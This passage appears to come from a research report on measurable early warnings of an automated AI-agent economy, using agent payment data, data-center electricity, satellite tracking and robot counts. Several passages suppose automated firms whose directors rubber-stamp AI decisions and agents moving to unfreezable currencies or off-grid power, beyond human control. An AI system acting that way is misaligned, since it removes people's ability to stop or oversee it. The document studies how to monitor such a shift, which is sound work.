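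Shen and colleagues' data also show how widely the number and value of payments can diverge. In December 2025, the contract handled 3,198 payments worth $108,700. In March 2026, it handled 240,098 payments worth $326. Neither month shows much trade. On one day in December, somebody sent $9,997 through a chain of wallets, splitting the amount in half at each step, so the same dollars were counted repeatedly. The median March payment was about a tenth of a cent.

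The payment company Visa funded a study with the data firm Artemis, *Agentic payments from the ground up*. The study covers several blockchains and excludes payments that look like tests or fake trades. It counts 109.6 million payments since May 2025, worth $15.0 million in total. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals imply about 14 cents. Most payments are probably tiny, with a few large ones raising the average.

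| Source | Period | What it counted | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 23, 2026 | Base, 30 facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | Several blockchains, minus suspected tests and fake trades | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base, 21 facilitators | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
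| Shen and colleagues | November 2025 to September 1, 2026 | One contract on Base | 0.4 million | $130,171 |

These totals differ mainly because of their scope, so comparing them without checking scope could be badly misleading. Shen and colleagues' contract handled 1,098 payments in August 2026, an apparent collapse from its peak in March. Shortly before August, Jin and colleagues' larger sample was averaging that many every four or five minutes.

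Levine compares three different figures for the same 30-day period in early 2026. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Blockchain data showed about $3 million, or $1.6 million after a filter for fake trades. An early-warning indicator would need a counting rule that stays fixed for years and is published with the figure.

### Purchases that never reach a public ledger

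Most money still moves through banks and card networks. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year. Visa has not disclosed how many of these came from AI agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that its agentic commerce business was still very small compared with the rest of Visa and would remain so through the following year.

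The best available estimate comes from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026. According to Hobart-Williams, the research found that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by count and 0.2% by value. In these purchases, an agent helps a shopper, but the seller may be an ordinary shop and the shopper may approve the order before paying. The fraction of transactions between agents must therefore be lower.

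The card networks are building labels that could eventually give better figures. Mastercard's Agent Pay program recognizes registered agents and makes them visible to banks and merchants. It can also attach a record of what the customer authorized, a feature called Verifiable Intent. x402 payments lack this information. If banks stored the information in a standard form, they could separate purchases that a customer confirmed from those an agent made under a general budget.

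These labels cover only agents that identify themselves, and some have a reason not to, because a merchant that recognizes an agent can block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary web browser. If more shops blocked agents, the labeled share could fall because agents had stopped identifying themselves.

Labels on the seller's side are rarer still, though they may appear in business payments. Visa (2026) announced a trial with BILL and Billtrust, two companies that handle invoices, in which AI agents carry out transactions for both buyers and suppliers. Visa expects automatic payment of invoices to be one of the first uses to succeed commercially. An invoice can be for thousands of dollars, so even a modest number of these payments could be worth more than all transactions on x402.

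Other purchases leave a payment record that doesn't show how much the agent used the service. Software companies commonly bill each other monthly, so an agent might use a mapping service a million times and leave one line on a credit card statement. Levine notes that sellers on x402 also accept cards, and that x402 lets an agent try a tool once without a subscription. An agent that becomes a regular customer may well switch to a subscription, and its later purchases would then not appear on the public ledger. Growth in agents' purchases could therefore lower the x402 count.

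Transfers inside a company may not involve any payment. A retailer's purchasing agent can request a forecast from the company's planning agent, receive it in seconds and spend $2 million based on it, but a bank would record only the final purchase. If two automated companies merged, bank records would miss their deals with each other for the same reason.

A survey could avoid some of these problems. A central bank could ask payment companies to draw a random sample of transactions and ask both sides whether a person or an AI agent had made the decision. With 10,000 transactions and a true fraction of 0.4%, the estimate would usually be accurate to within about 0.12 percentage points. To estimate the fraction by value, the bank would sample dollars instead of transactions, as auditors do, so that larger payments would be more likely to be selected. The answers would be only as accurate as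 the respondents' knowledge of their own software, but the survey would cover cards, invoices and blockchains.

### How much money this is

Americans spent about $1.2 trillion online in 2024, according to the Census Bureau, or roughly $910 billion per 280 days, the length of the period Ling and colleagues studied. During the study period, x402 on Base handled $1 for every $21,000 of that spending, or $1 for every $45,000 if fictitious payments are excluded. Payments that demonstrably reached a named service amounted to $1 for every $4.8 million.

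These figures compare sizes and are not true shares, because x402 users live all over the world and mostly buy data and computing rather than consumer goods. They still show that the value is negligible. The number of transactions is also small compared with Visa's, since Visa processes 136.7 million in a little over four hours.

Purchases through shopping agents already involve far more money than x402 payments. If the worldwide estimate of 0.2% also held for the United States, agents would handle about $2.4 billion of online purchases a year, around 40 times the annual rate for x402 on Base. Filling the gaps in card and invoice data therefore matters more for detecting a shift of economic power to AI agents than tracking x402 totals.

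### When machines mostly traded with machines

Financial markets reached high levels of machine-to-machine trade long ago. The best-known example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a large investor started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and avoids holding anything for long. As prices fell, their programs began selling the contracts back and forth to each other.

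In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Much like the payments on Base, the contracts were circulating among a few parties without much demand behind them. In 2010, however, another program was acting on the inflated volume. The volume made the market look able to absorb more sales, so the selling program sold faster.

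The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual stocks. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

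The 49% is the high-frequency traders' share of the volume. It only approximates the fraction of trades between machines, because some of their partners were people and some of the other traders also used software. Even so, such a fraction is a poor way to tell danger from routine. The SEC had noted a few months earlier that estimates of high-frequency trading were typically half of all US stock trading or more. Nearly all trading days at that level passed without trouble, so an alarm set at 49% would have sounded constantly.

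The futures exchange knew which account was behind every trade, which is far more than anyone knows about x402 transactions, but regulators still took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged a trader based near London with manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash. If half an hour of trading takes months to explain, people could not review every transaction in an economy of AI agents.

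In 2010, a working brake and the exchanges' power to cancel trades afterward limited the damage. x402 also has brakes for now. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address, and Coinbase could refuse to relay the payments that pass through it. If agents moved to a currency that no company could freeze, as automated firms do in one version of Critch's story, the fraction of transactions between them might not change, but people would have lost one way to stop them.

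## Growth in data-center electricity use

Electricity use is expensive to fake, unlike a blockchain payment, which can be faked for a fraction of a cent. Equipment that draws one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs around $600 million.

AI cannot run without electricity, and utilities meter what they deliver because they charge for it. Large data centers are also hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the chips in these centers would overheat without massive chillers, which are visible in good satellite images.

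A machine economy that grew quickly would need computing that grew quickly, so the growth rate matters more than the level. It is easiest to judge as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 30% a year, this is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. At 100% a year, it is exactly one year.

### The world, the United States and China

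The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's newer outlook, from November 2026, projects slightly more, roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The scenario behind that figure includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force.

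The most detailed American estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report puts data-center consumption at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

Figures for China's data centers are scarcer. In April 2025, the IEA estimated that they used about a quarter of the world total in 2024, or roughly 100 TWh, and expected their use to increase by about 175 TWh by 2030. Data-center growth would be hard to detect in China's overall electricity statistics. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, Chinese demand grew by 5.2% in 2025. China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, so that growth alone was larger than the consumption of all the world's data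 centers.

| | Starting point | Projection for 2030 | Implied annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14% | 5.2 years |
| United States | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh | 23% | 3.4 years |
| China | About 100 TWh (2024) | About 275 TWh | 18% | About 4 years |

Electricity use is growing much faster in data centers built for AI than in other data centers. The IEA estimates that AI data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a rate that would double their use in 1.7 years. Binder's self-reproducing machine economy would double every one to three years, so the current growth rate already fits that scenario. But people are ordering, financing and building these data centers, which the growth rate alone doesn't show.

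The IEA's forecast can serve as a baseline. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, which means growth would slow to about 25% a year. If growth stayed at 50%, they would use more than seven times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. A gap that large between actual use and the forecast would at least require an explanation.

### What utilities meter and what researchers model

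These totals come mostly from models. A utility knows how much electricity it delivers to a building, but the bill does not show how much of it ran AI, and no agency collects all the bills. Smith and colleagues build their American estimate from equipment instead:

1. They start with market researchers' figures for how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year.
2. They add up the shipments over the equipment's expected life, which is five years for servers with AI chips, to find out how many are running.
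3. They multiply each type of server by its average power draw.
4. They add storage and networking equipment, then scale up the total to cover cooling and losses. In 2024, American data centers used 1.45 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone.

The third step involves a lot of guesswork because a server draws much less power when it is idle. A server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle averages 3.2 kilowatts if it works 20% of the time. If it instead works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 4.5, or 41% more. Smith and colleagues had almost no measurements of how busy commercial AI servers are, and the experts they consulted disagreed about idle power. When they assumed busier servers with higher idle power but the same number of chips, their projection for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh.

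Chip shipments are also uncertain, especially for the chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves, because these companies rarely disclose how many they install. Smith and colleagues' main projection treats all such chips as located in the United States, although Google also rents out computing time on its chips in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. The IEA used a broadly similar method for its 2025 projection for the United States but arrived at only about 430 TWh for 2030, largely because it assumed different shipments.

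The two organizations also separate AI from other computing differently. Smith and colleagues count servers with AI chips wherever they are, plus a proportion of high-memory servers without such chips, and expect them to use 55% of American data-center electricity in 2030. The IEA reports on whole sites that focus on AI. An AI server in an ordinary corporate data center would count as AI for Smith and colleagues but not for the IEA, so the two series can't be treated as one continuous measure.

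Revisions to estimates can mislead in a similar way. Berkeley Lab's previous report estimated American data-center consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh. Its new report implies about 168 TWh, and therefore growth of 14% in 2024. An analyst who compared the new figure for 2024 with the old one for 2023 would calculate growth of 9% and a doubling time of eight years instead of five.

Metered national totals provide a rough check on the models. Walton (2026) reports in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total electricity use to rise 2% in 2026 and another 2% in 2027, driven by data centers and manufacturing. Two percent is a little over 80 TWh. Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply that data centers alone will add about 68 TWh in 2026. That leaves little for new factories, so either other uses are falling or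 one of the forecasts is off.

Forecasts in gigawatts can be hard to compare because average power draw differs from grid-connection capacity. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American demand of about 118 GW by 2030. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh equals an average draw of only 74 GW. However, data centers use about half the capacity of their grid connections, so Smith and colleagues estimate that the same sites would need connections totaling 148 GW. Comparing an average-draw figure with a later connection-capacity figure could therefore make demand appear to have doubled when it had not.

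### Will data centers have to report?

EIA has begun to replace estimates of data-center electricity use with reports from data centers. In March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that run data centers (EIA, 2026). In April, Senator Warren's office (2026) announced that EIA planned to complete the pilots by September 30 and then conduct a mandatory national survey.

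On November 27, 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a survey of data-center energy use. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), Form EIA-872 would go to every data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the first survey, covering 2026, would run later that year. EIA has not yet published the questions or specified in its notice whether answering will be mandatory. It would release only totals, so outsiders could track national growth but not the growth of any one company.

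Utilities may have to report as well. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill that Congress passed on December 1. The bill would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry. Federal regulators have also approved a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more. These measures could be more useful than a survey of operators, because a utility has its own meter readings and less reason to understate them.

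Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their annual energy use to a European database, with an exception for defense and civil protection. The public sees only totals, and operators do not have to report AI's share separately.

### Counting fans from above

Satellite images are available much sooner than official statistics. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding AI data centers through news, company announcements and images, then confirming them by looking for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses may be as large, but they do not need all three.

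Epoch AI then estimates a site's power from its cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits its computing. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans on each cooling unit to estimate how much heat the unit can remove, based on specifications for hundreds of products. It multiplies this by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.

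At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Permits can also show the number and size of planned diesel generators, which developers usually have to report to local authorities because the generators pollute the air.

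According to Epoch AI, about 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When AI data centers are growing 50% a year, an error of that size equals about ten months of growth. Growth rates should be more reliable than levels, because overestimating a site by the same proportion every year doesn't affect its estimated growth rate. But errors can be much larger when researchers misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

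Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts often escape notice, and Amazon's standard building is harder to spot because it has no obvious fans outside. If researchers find more old sites each year, the database grows faster than the industry. An analyst can avoid this error by tracking a fixed group of sites, but that would leave out new ones.

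The IEA also uses its own satellite tracking and finds that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that also relies on images.

Construction can provide an early warning, since developers clear land and apply for permits long before they switch on any chips. It also produces false alarms, because companies often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, and the IEA expects some planned projects will never go ahead. Finished buildings can stand partly empty while their owners wait for chips, so Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether a site is running.

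### More AI from the same electricity

Even if metered perfectly, electricity use would be a poor measure of how much work AI does, because AI's efficiency is changing so fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the energy needed for the same work fell at that rate, data centers could do 13 times as much work of that quality after one year, and 169 times as much after two, without using more electricity.

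The cost of an answer can fall without its energy use falling. Software that gets the same answer from fewer hours of chip time reduces both, but cheaper chip rental or a smaller profit for the AI company reduces only the cost. How fast the cost falls also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder one.

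The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, but also that people now give AI much heavier tasks, which pushes energy use back up. Making a video or having an agent carry out a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. A company could stop producing 500 short answers a day, use an agent to negotiate one supply contract instead, and see no change in its electricity use, even though the switch would be important to an observer worried about automated firms.

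Electricity use is hard to convert into an amount of AI activity. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites estimates of 0.24 to 3 watt-hours for a single query to a language model. At those rates, one terawatt-hour could power anywhere from about 330 billion to 4.2 trillion queries.

Measures closer to AI's output have been growing faster than electricity use. In the table below, the electricity, user and revenue figures come from the IEA, and the two chip figures come from a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

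| Measure | Growth over a recent year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centers | 1.17 times | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centers | 1.5 times | 1.7 years |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Active users of major AI models | 3 times | 8 months |
| Capacity of AI chips to run agents | 4.6 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Revenue of major AI model providers | 5 times | 5 months |

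Capacity to run agents seems to be doubling nearly four times as fast as the electricity use of AI-focused sites, although the years compared do not match exactly and some of the chips companies have bought may not be running yet. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity accounts for calculating speed as well as memory and the connections between chips, because memory and connections often limit how fast a model can respond. A warning based on electricity use alone could come years later than one based on this capacity.

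Data-center electricity use can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to AI. The IEA reports shortages of memory chips and gas turbines, and long waits for grid connections. If power ran short, companies might move computing from chatbots to more profitable automated businesses, so the economy could become more automated while electricity use hardly grew.

### What the computing is for

A data center running chatbots that help students with homework looks the same from outside as one running automated firms. Both have chips, chillers and a large electricity bill. They differ in who gives the instructions and whether anybody checks the results, and electricity meters don't measure either.

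Automated firms might use too little electricity to stand out from the ordinary growth in data-center demand. In Smith and colleagues' model, two AI chips in a typical new server together draw about one kilowatt on average. If an AI agent needed that much around the clock and an automated firm ran ten agents, 10,000 such firms would use about 0.9 TWh a year. The world's data centers added about 70 TWh in 2025, roughly 80 times as much.

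Electricity also bears directly on oversight because a utility can cut off a data center's power. That is becoming less certain as American developers facing long waits for grid connections build their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA expects these plants to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. A gas company could still stop supplying fuel to such sites, but they may not appear in an electric utility's records. EIA included questions about on-site generation in its pilots. The share of AI computing powered by on-site generation could be worth tracking alongside total consumption, since it affects who can switch a site off.

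It would also help to know how much of AI servers' electricity goes to training models and how much to running them. Training produces new models, while automated firms would mostly run existing ones. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030, whereas Korinek and McKelvey assumed that it took half of all computing. If the true share fell from 35% to 17% in a year when AI servers' total consumption rose by 20%, electricity for running models would rise by more than half, and most of that growth would not be visible in the total.

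Hourly readings of electricity use might reveal some of this without the companies' help. Servers that answer people's questions are busiest when people are awake, while training runs day and night. If electricity use at a site known to serve customers stopped rising and falling each day, the agents there might be doing more work on their own schedule, as with the payment times that Ling and colleagues studied. But a company could produce the same pattern by training models overnight on servers that would otherwise sit idle.

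Identifying large customers would probably narrow the question most. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts and names Google as the owner of the chips, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. The terms are often secret when one company rents chips from another. Regulators could ask cloud companies for a confidential list of everyone who rents more than, say, five megawatts, and compare it with payroll records to find customers with very few employees, which would be worth visiting.

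Many automated firms would not appear on that list, because they would buy AI by subscription from a model provider instead of renting chips. To reveal them, the provider would also have to report its largest customers. ARI wants Congress to make data centers report electricity use in much more detail, but a breakdown of a building's consumption would not identify the people or companies using the power. Even a complete list of customers would contain only legal names, and some could belong to companies whose directors sign whatever the AI proposes.

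## Growth in robots and the energy they use

A data center can make an automated firm's decisions, but it can't replace broken chillers, mine copper or drive a truck. As long as an automated economy depends on people for this work, they have leverage because they can refuse to do it. Robots that could do the work would take that leverage away, so robots need a separate indicator.

### Five million industrial robots

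The most complete statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
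|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

IFR (2026) uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. This definition includes a welding arm in a car factory but excludes self-driving mining trucks, which an economy without human workers would need in large numbers.

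The installation figures are fairly reliable because nearly all suppliers report their sales, as IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots* explains. The number of robots in use is an estimate based on an assumption about how long they last. The 2025 figures imply that roughly 190,000 robots went out of service during the year. If factories keep robots longer than IFR assumes, the true number in use is higher.

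A high number of robots is poor evidence that people have lost control. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, seven times the world average, and people still run its factories.

### How many humanoids?

Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, so they might replace human workers without employers having to redesign every workplace. In the newest count, the research firm Counterpoint found that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026).

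Other counts differ considerably. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100 and another, from Counterpoint, of more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000.

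IFR's own figure is much lower, at about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025. It covers full-size models, taller than 140 centimeters, for commercial and professional use (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). IFR excludes consumer and military models but does not require that a humanoid have legs (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids of all kinds that year.

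Few humanoid robots do the work of a mechanic or a miner. IDC (2026) found that shows, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 13% of humanoids and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Together that is about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories install more than 600,000 conventional robots a year. IFR notes that humanoids often still need a remote human operator, so people do some of the work that appears automated.

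### Estimating robots' electricity use

Ordinary utility records do not show how much electricity robots use. A factory's meter covers the whole building, including the lights, compressors and furnaces, and a mobile robot may charge from a wall socket. Some factories meter individual machines, but IFR's headline figures count robots, not kilowatt-hours. An outsider therefore has to multiply three numbers:

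1. **Stock.** IFR's estimate is 5 million industrial robots.
2. **Average power.** *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) assumes about one kilowatt per humanoid. This is a modeling assumption, not a measurement. A small assembly arm may need less and a heavy welding arm more, so a range of half a kilowatt to two kilowatts seems reasonable.
3. **Hours of use.** One shift is about 2,000 hours a year, two shifts are about 4,000, and a robot that never stops works 8,760.

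| Estimate | Average power | Hours a year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 kW | 2,000 | 5 TWh |
| Middle | 1 kW | 4,000 | 20 TWh |
| High | 2 kW | 8,760 | 88 TWh |

The middle estimate is about 4% of the 485 TWh that the world's data centers used in 2025, with a range of 1% to 18%. Other robots add little to the total. Even 60,000 humanoids, each drawing a kilowatt continuously, would use about half a terawatt-hour a year. A hundred million robot vacuum cleaners, each running at 30 watts for an hour a day, would use about one terawatt-hour a year.

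If robots keep working the same hours, 9% growth adds about 2 TWh a year to the middle estimate, while data centers add about 70 TWh a year. Matching data centers' current consumption would take 55 million robots running nonstop at one kilowatt each. Anyone counting robots would therefore notice their growth years before it stood out in national electricity statistics.

The estimate also leaves out the computers that control the robots. Binder's central assumption is that a 12-kilowatt server can do the thinking of about 30 people, or 0.4 kilowatts per robot. The true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower, because the computing needed to match a human brain is so uncertain. The electricity used by any of these servers in data centers is already included in the data-center total.

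Counting robots is easier than measuring the energy they use, because manufacturers know how many they have sold. Sales of parts could give an earlier signal, since manufacturers have to buy parts before building robots. Battery sales would be a poor indicator because the world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and a million humanoids with two-kilowatt-hour batteries would use only 0.1% of that.

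Precision reducers are more informative. These gears let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other product used any. A large expansion of reducer factories would therefore suggest that manufacturers expected to build far more robots. But a switch to more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, so demand for reducers could rise sharply even if robot production did not.

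### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Judging whether robots are multiplying dangerously fast requires a rough estimate of how fast they could multiply without people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.

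Like Binder's earlier estimate of the von Neumann growth rate, the calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that households consume nothing. Its main inputs are 2017 US input-output tables for 402 industries and government data on each industry's equipment and buildings. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Making robots and chips therefore takes up a small part of the economy, and even a tenfold increase in their cost would slow growth only modestly.

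In standard notation, the calculation looks for the fastest growth rate *g* at which the economy's output covers everything it needs:

x = Ax + δKx + gKx

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *Ax* is the materials the industries use up, *Kx* is the equipment and buildings they need, and *δ* is the fraction of these that wears out each year. The last term is the new equipment that growth requires.

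With a single product, the formula becomes *g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *δ*. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 55 cents of equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. Then *g* is 0.50/0.55 − 0.10, or about 0.81, and the economy doubles in a little over ten months. For the full tables, with factories running about as hard as they would in a national emergency, Binder gets 0.788, which gives a similar doubling time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

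Full automation matters far more than any of these numbers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Binder's machine economy avoids this labor shortage only if machines can do every job in it. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. His argument holds if most people can learn the remaining task. If that task were repairing the machines that make advanced chips, few of the freed workers could do it, and growth would stall much sooner.

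The estimate also describes an economy that has already reorganized itself around heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from today's economy, which invests a fraction *s* of its output *Y* in the automated sector every year. The automated sector's capital after *t* years is then

K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The table below applies this formula with *g* = 0.788 and *s* = 5%, assuming that each dollar of yearly output requires $3 of capital.

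| Years after the start | Automated output as a share of the old economy's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 107% |

Growth in the first year could look like that of an ordinary good year, but more than half of the five-year growth comes in the last year. With twice as much investment, total output would double only about ten months sooner.

Rising prices and long waiting lists for machine tools could be a better early warning than factory employment or electricity generation. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and might even draw more people into factories. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then only two more to double again.

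Binder's doubling time agrees with a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Like Binder, they assumed full automation. They also describe an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and robot counts would largely miss that stage.

Growth could also be faster than Binder's headline figure. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes that companies can adapt their production methods, for example by putting up cheaper, shorter-lived buildings, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

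### Mines, permits and missing parts

Exhausting the best mines would slow this rapid growth only slightly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that extracting a given amount of copper, nickel, lead or zinc from poorer deposits would take two or three times as much equipment. Because metal mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 and add roughly eight days to the doubling time.

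Oil is a more serious constraint. Building the equipment for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder concludes that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. One commenter pointed out that factories can also make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas. The commenter also calculated that mining today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics need some gold.

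The calculation is less reliable for specialized parts, because its tables record average costs for whole industries and can't show when a factory is waiting for a machine that only one company knows how to build. A commenter suggested that advanced chip production might be such a bottleneck, because it is complex and takes years to expand. Binder doubted it, since making chips requires only a small share of the economy's equipment, but he had not investigated in detail and acknowledged that the tables might hide the problem within a larger sector. Even an inexpensive part can limit production if robots can't work without it. Another commenter thought that older types of chip would be much easier to produce in quantity, so the risk of a bottleneck depends heavily on which chips robots need.

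Permits could slow growth even if machines could make everything. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months. If an office approved a fixed number of factories a year, and the government could still enforce its decisions, growth would become linear instead of exponential.

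Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder says annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That seems too strong for a country that refuses permits. Binder's argument about the whole world is more convincing, because any country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer than those that did not.

### What growth rate would be a warning?

The numbers of different kinds of robots are growing at very different rates. The production figures in the table below are Denain and Rivière's trends for 2022 to 2025.

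| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 8 years |
| Production of robotic arms | 8 years |
| Production of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 3.5 years |
| Sales of professional service robots, at 2025 growth | 3.2 years |
| Production of drones | 2.7 years |
| Production of four-legged robots | 10 months |
| Production of humanoids | 6 months |
| Binder's fully automated economy | About 1 year |

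The number of humanoid and four-legged robots is already growing faster than Binder's economy would, but only because it started near zero. A warning indicator based on that growth rate would already have been triggered, even though most humanoids are used for performances, teaching or data collection. The stock of industrial robots is a better indicator because these robots do productive work and already number in the millions. That stock takes about eight times as long to double as Binder's economy would.

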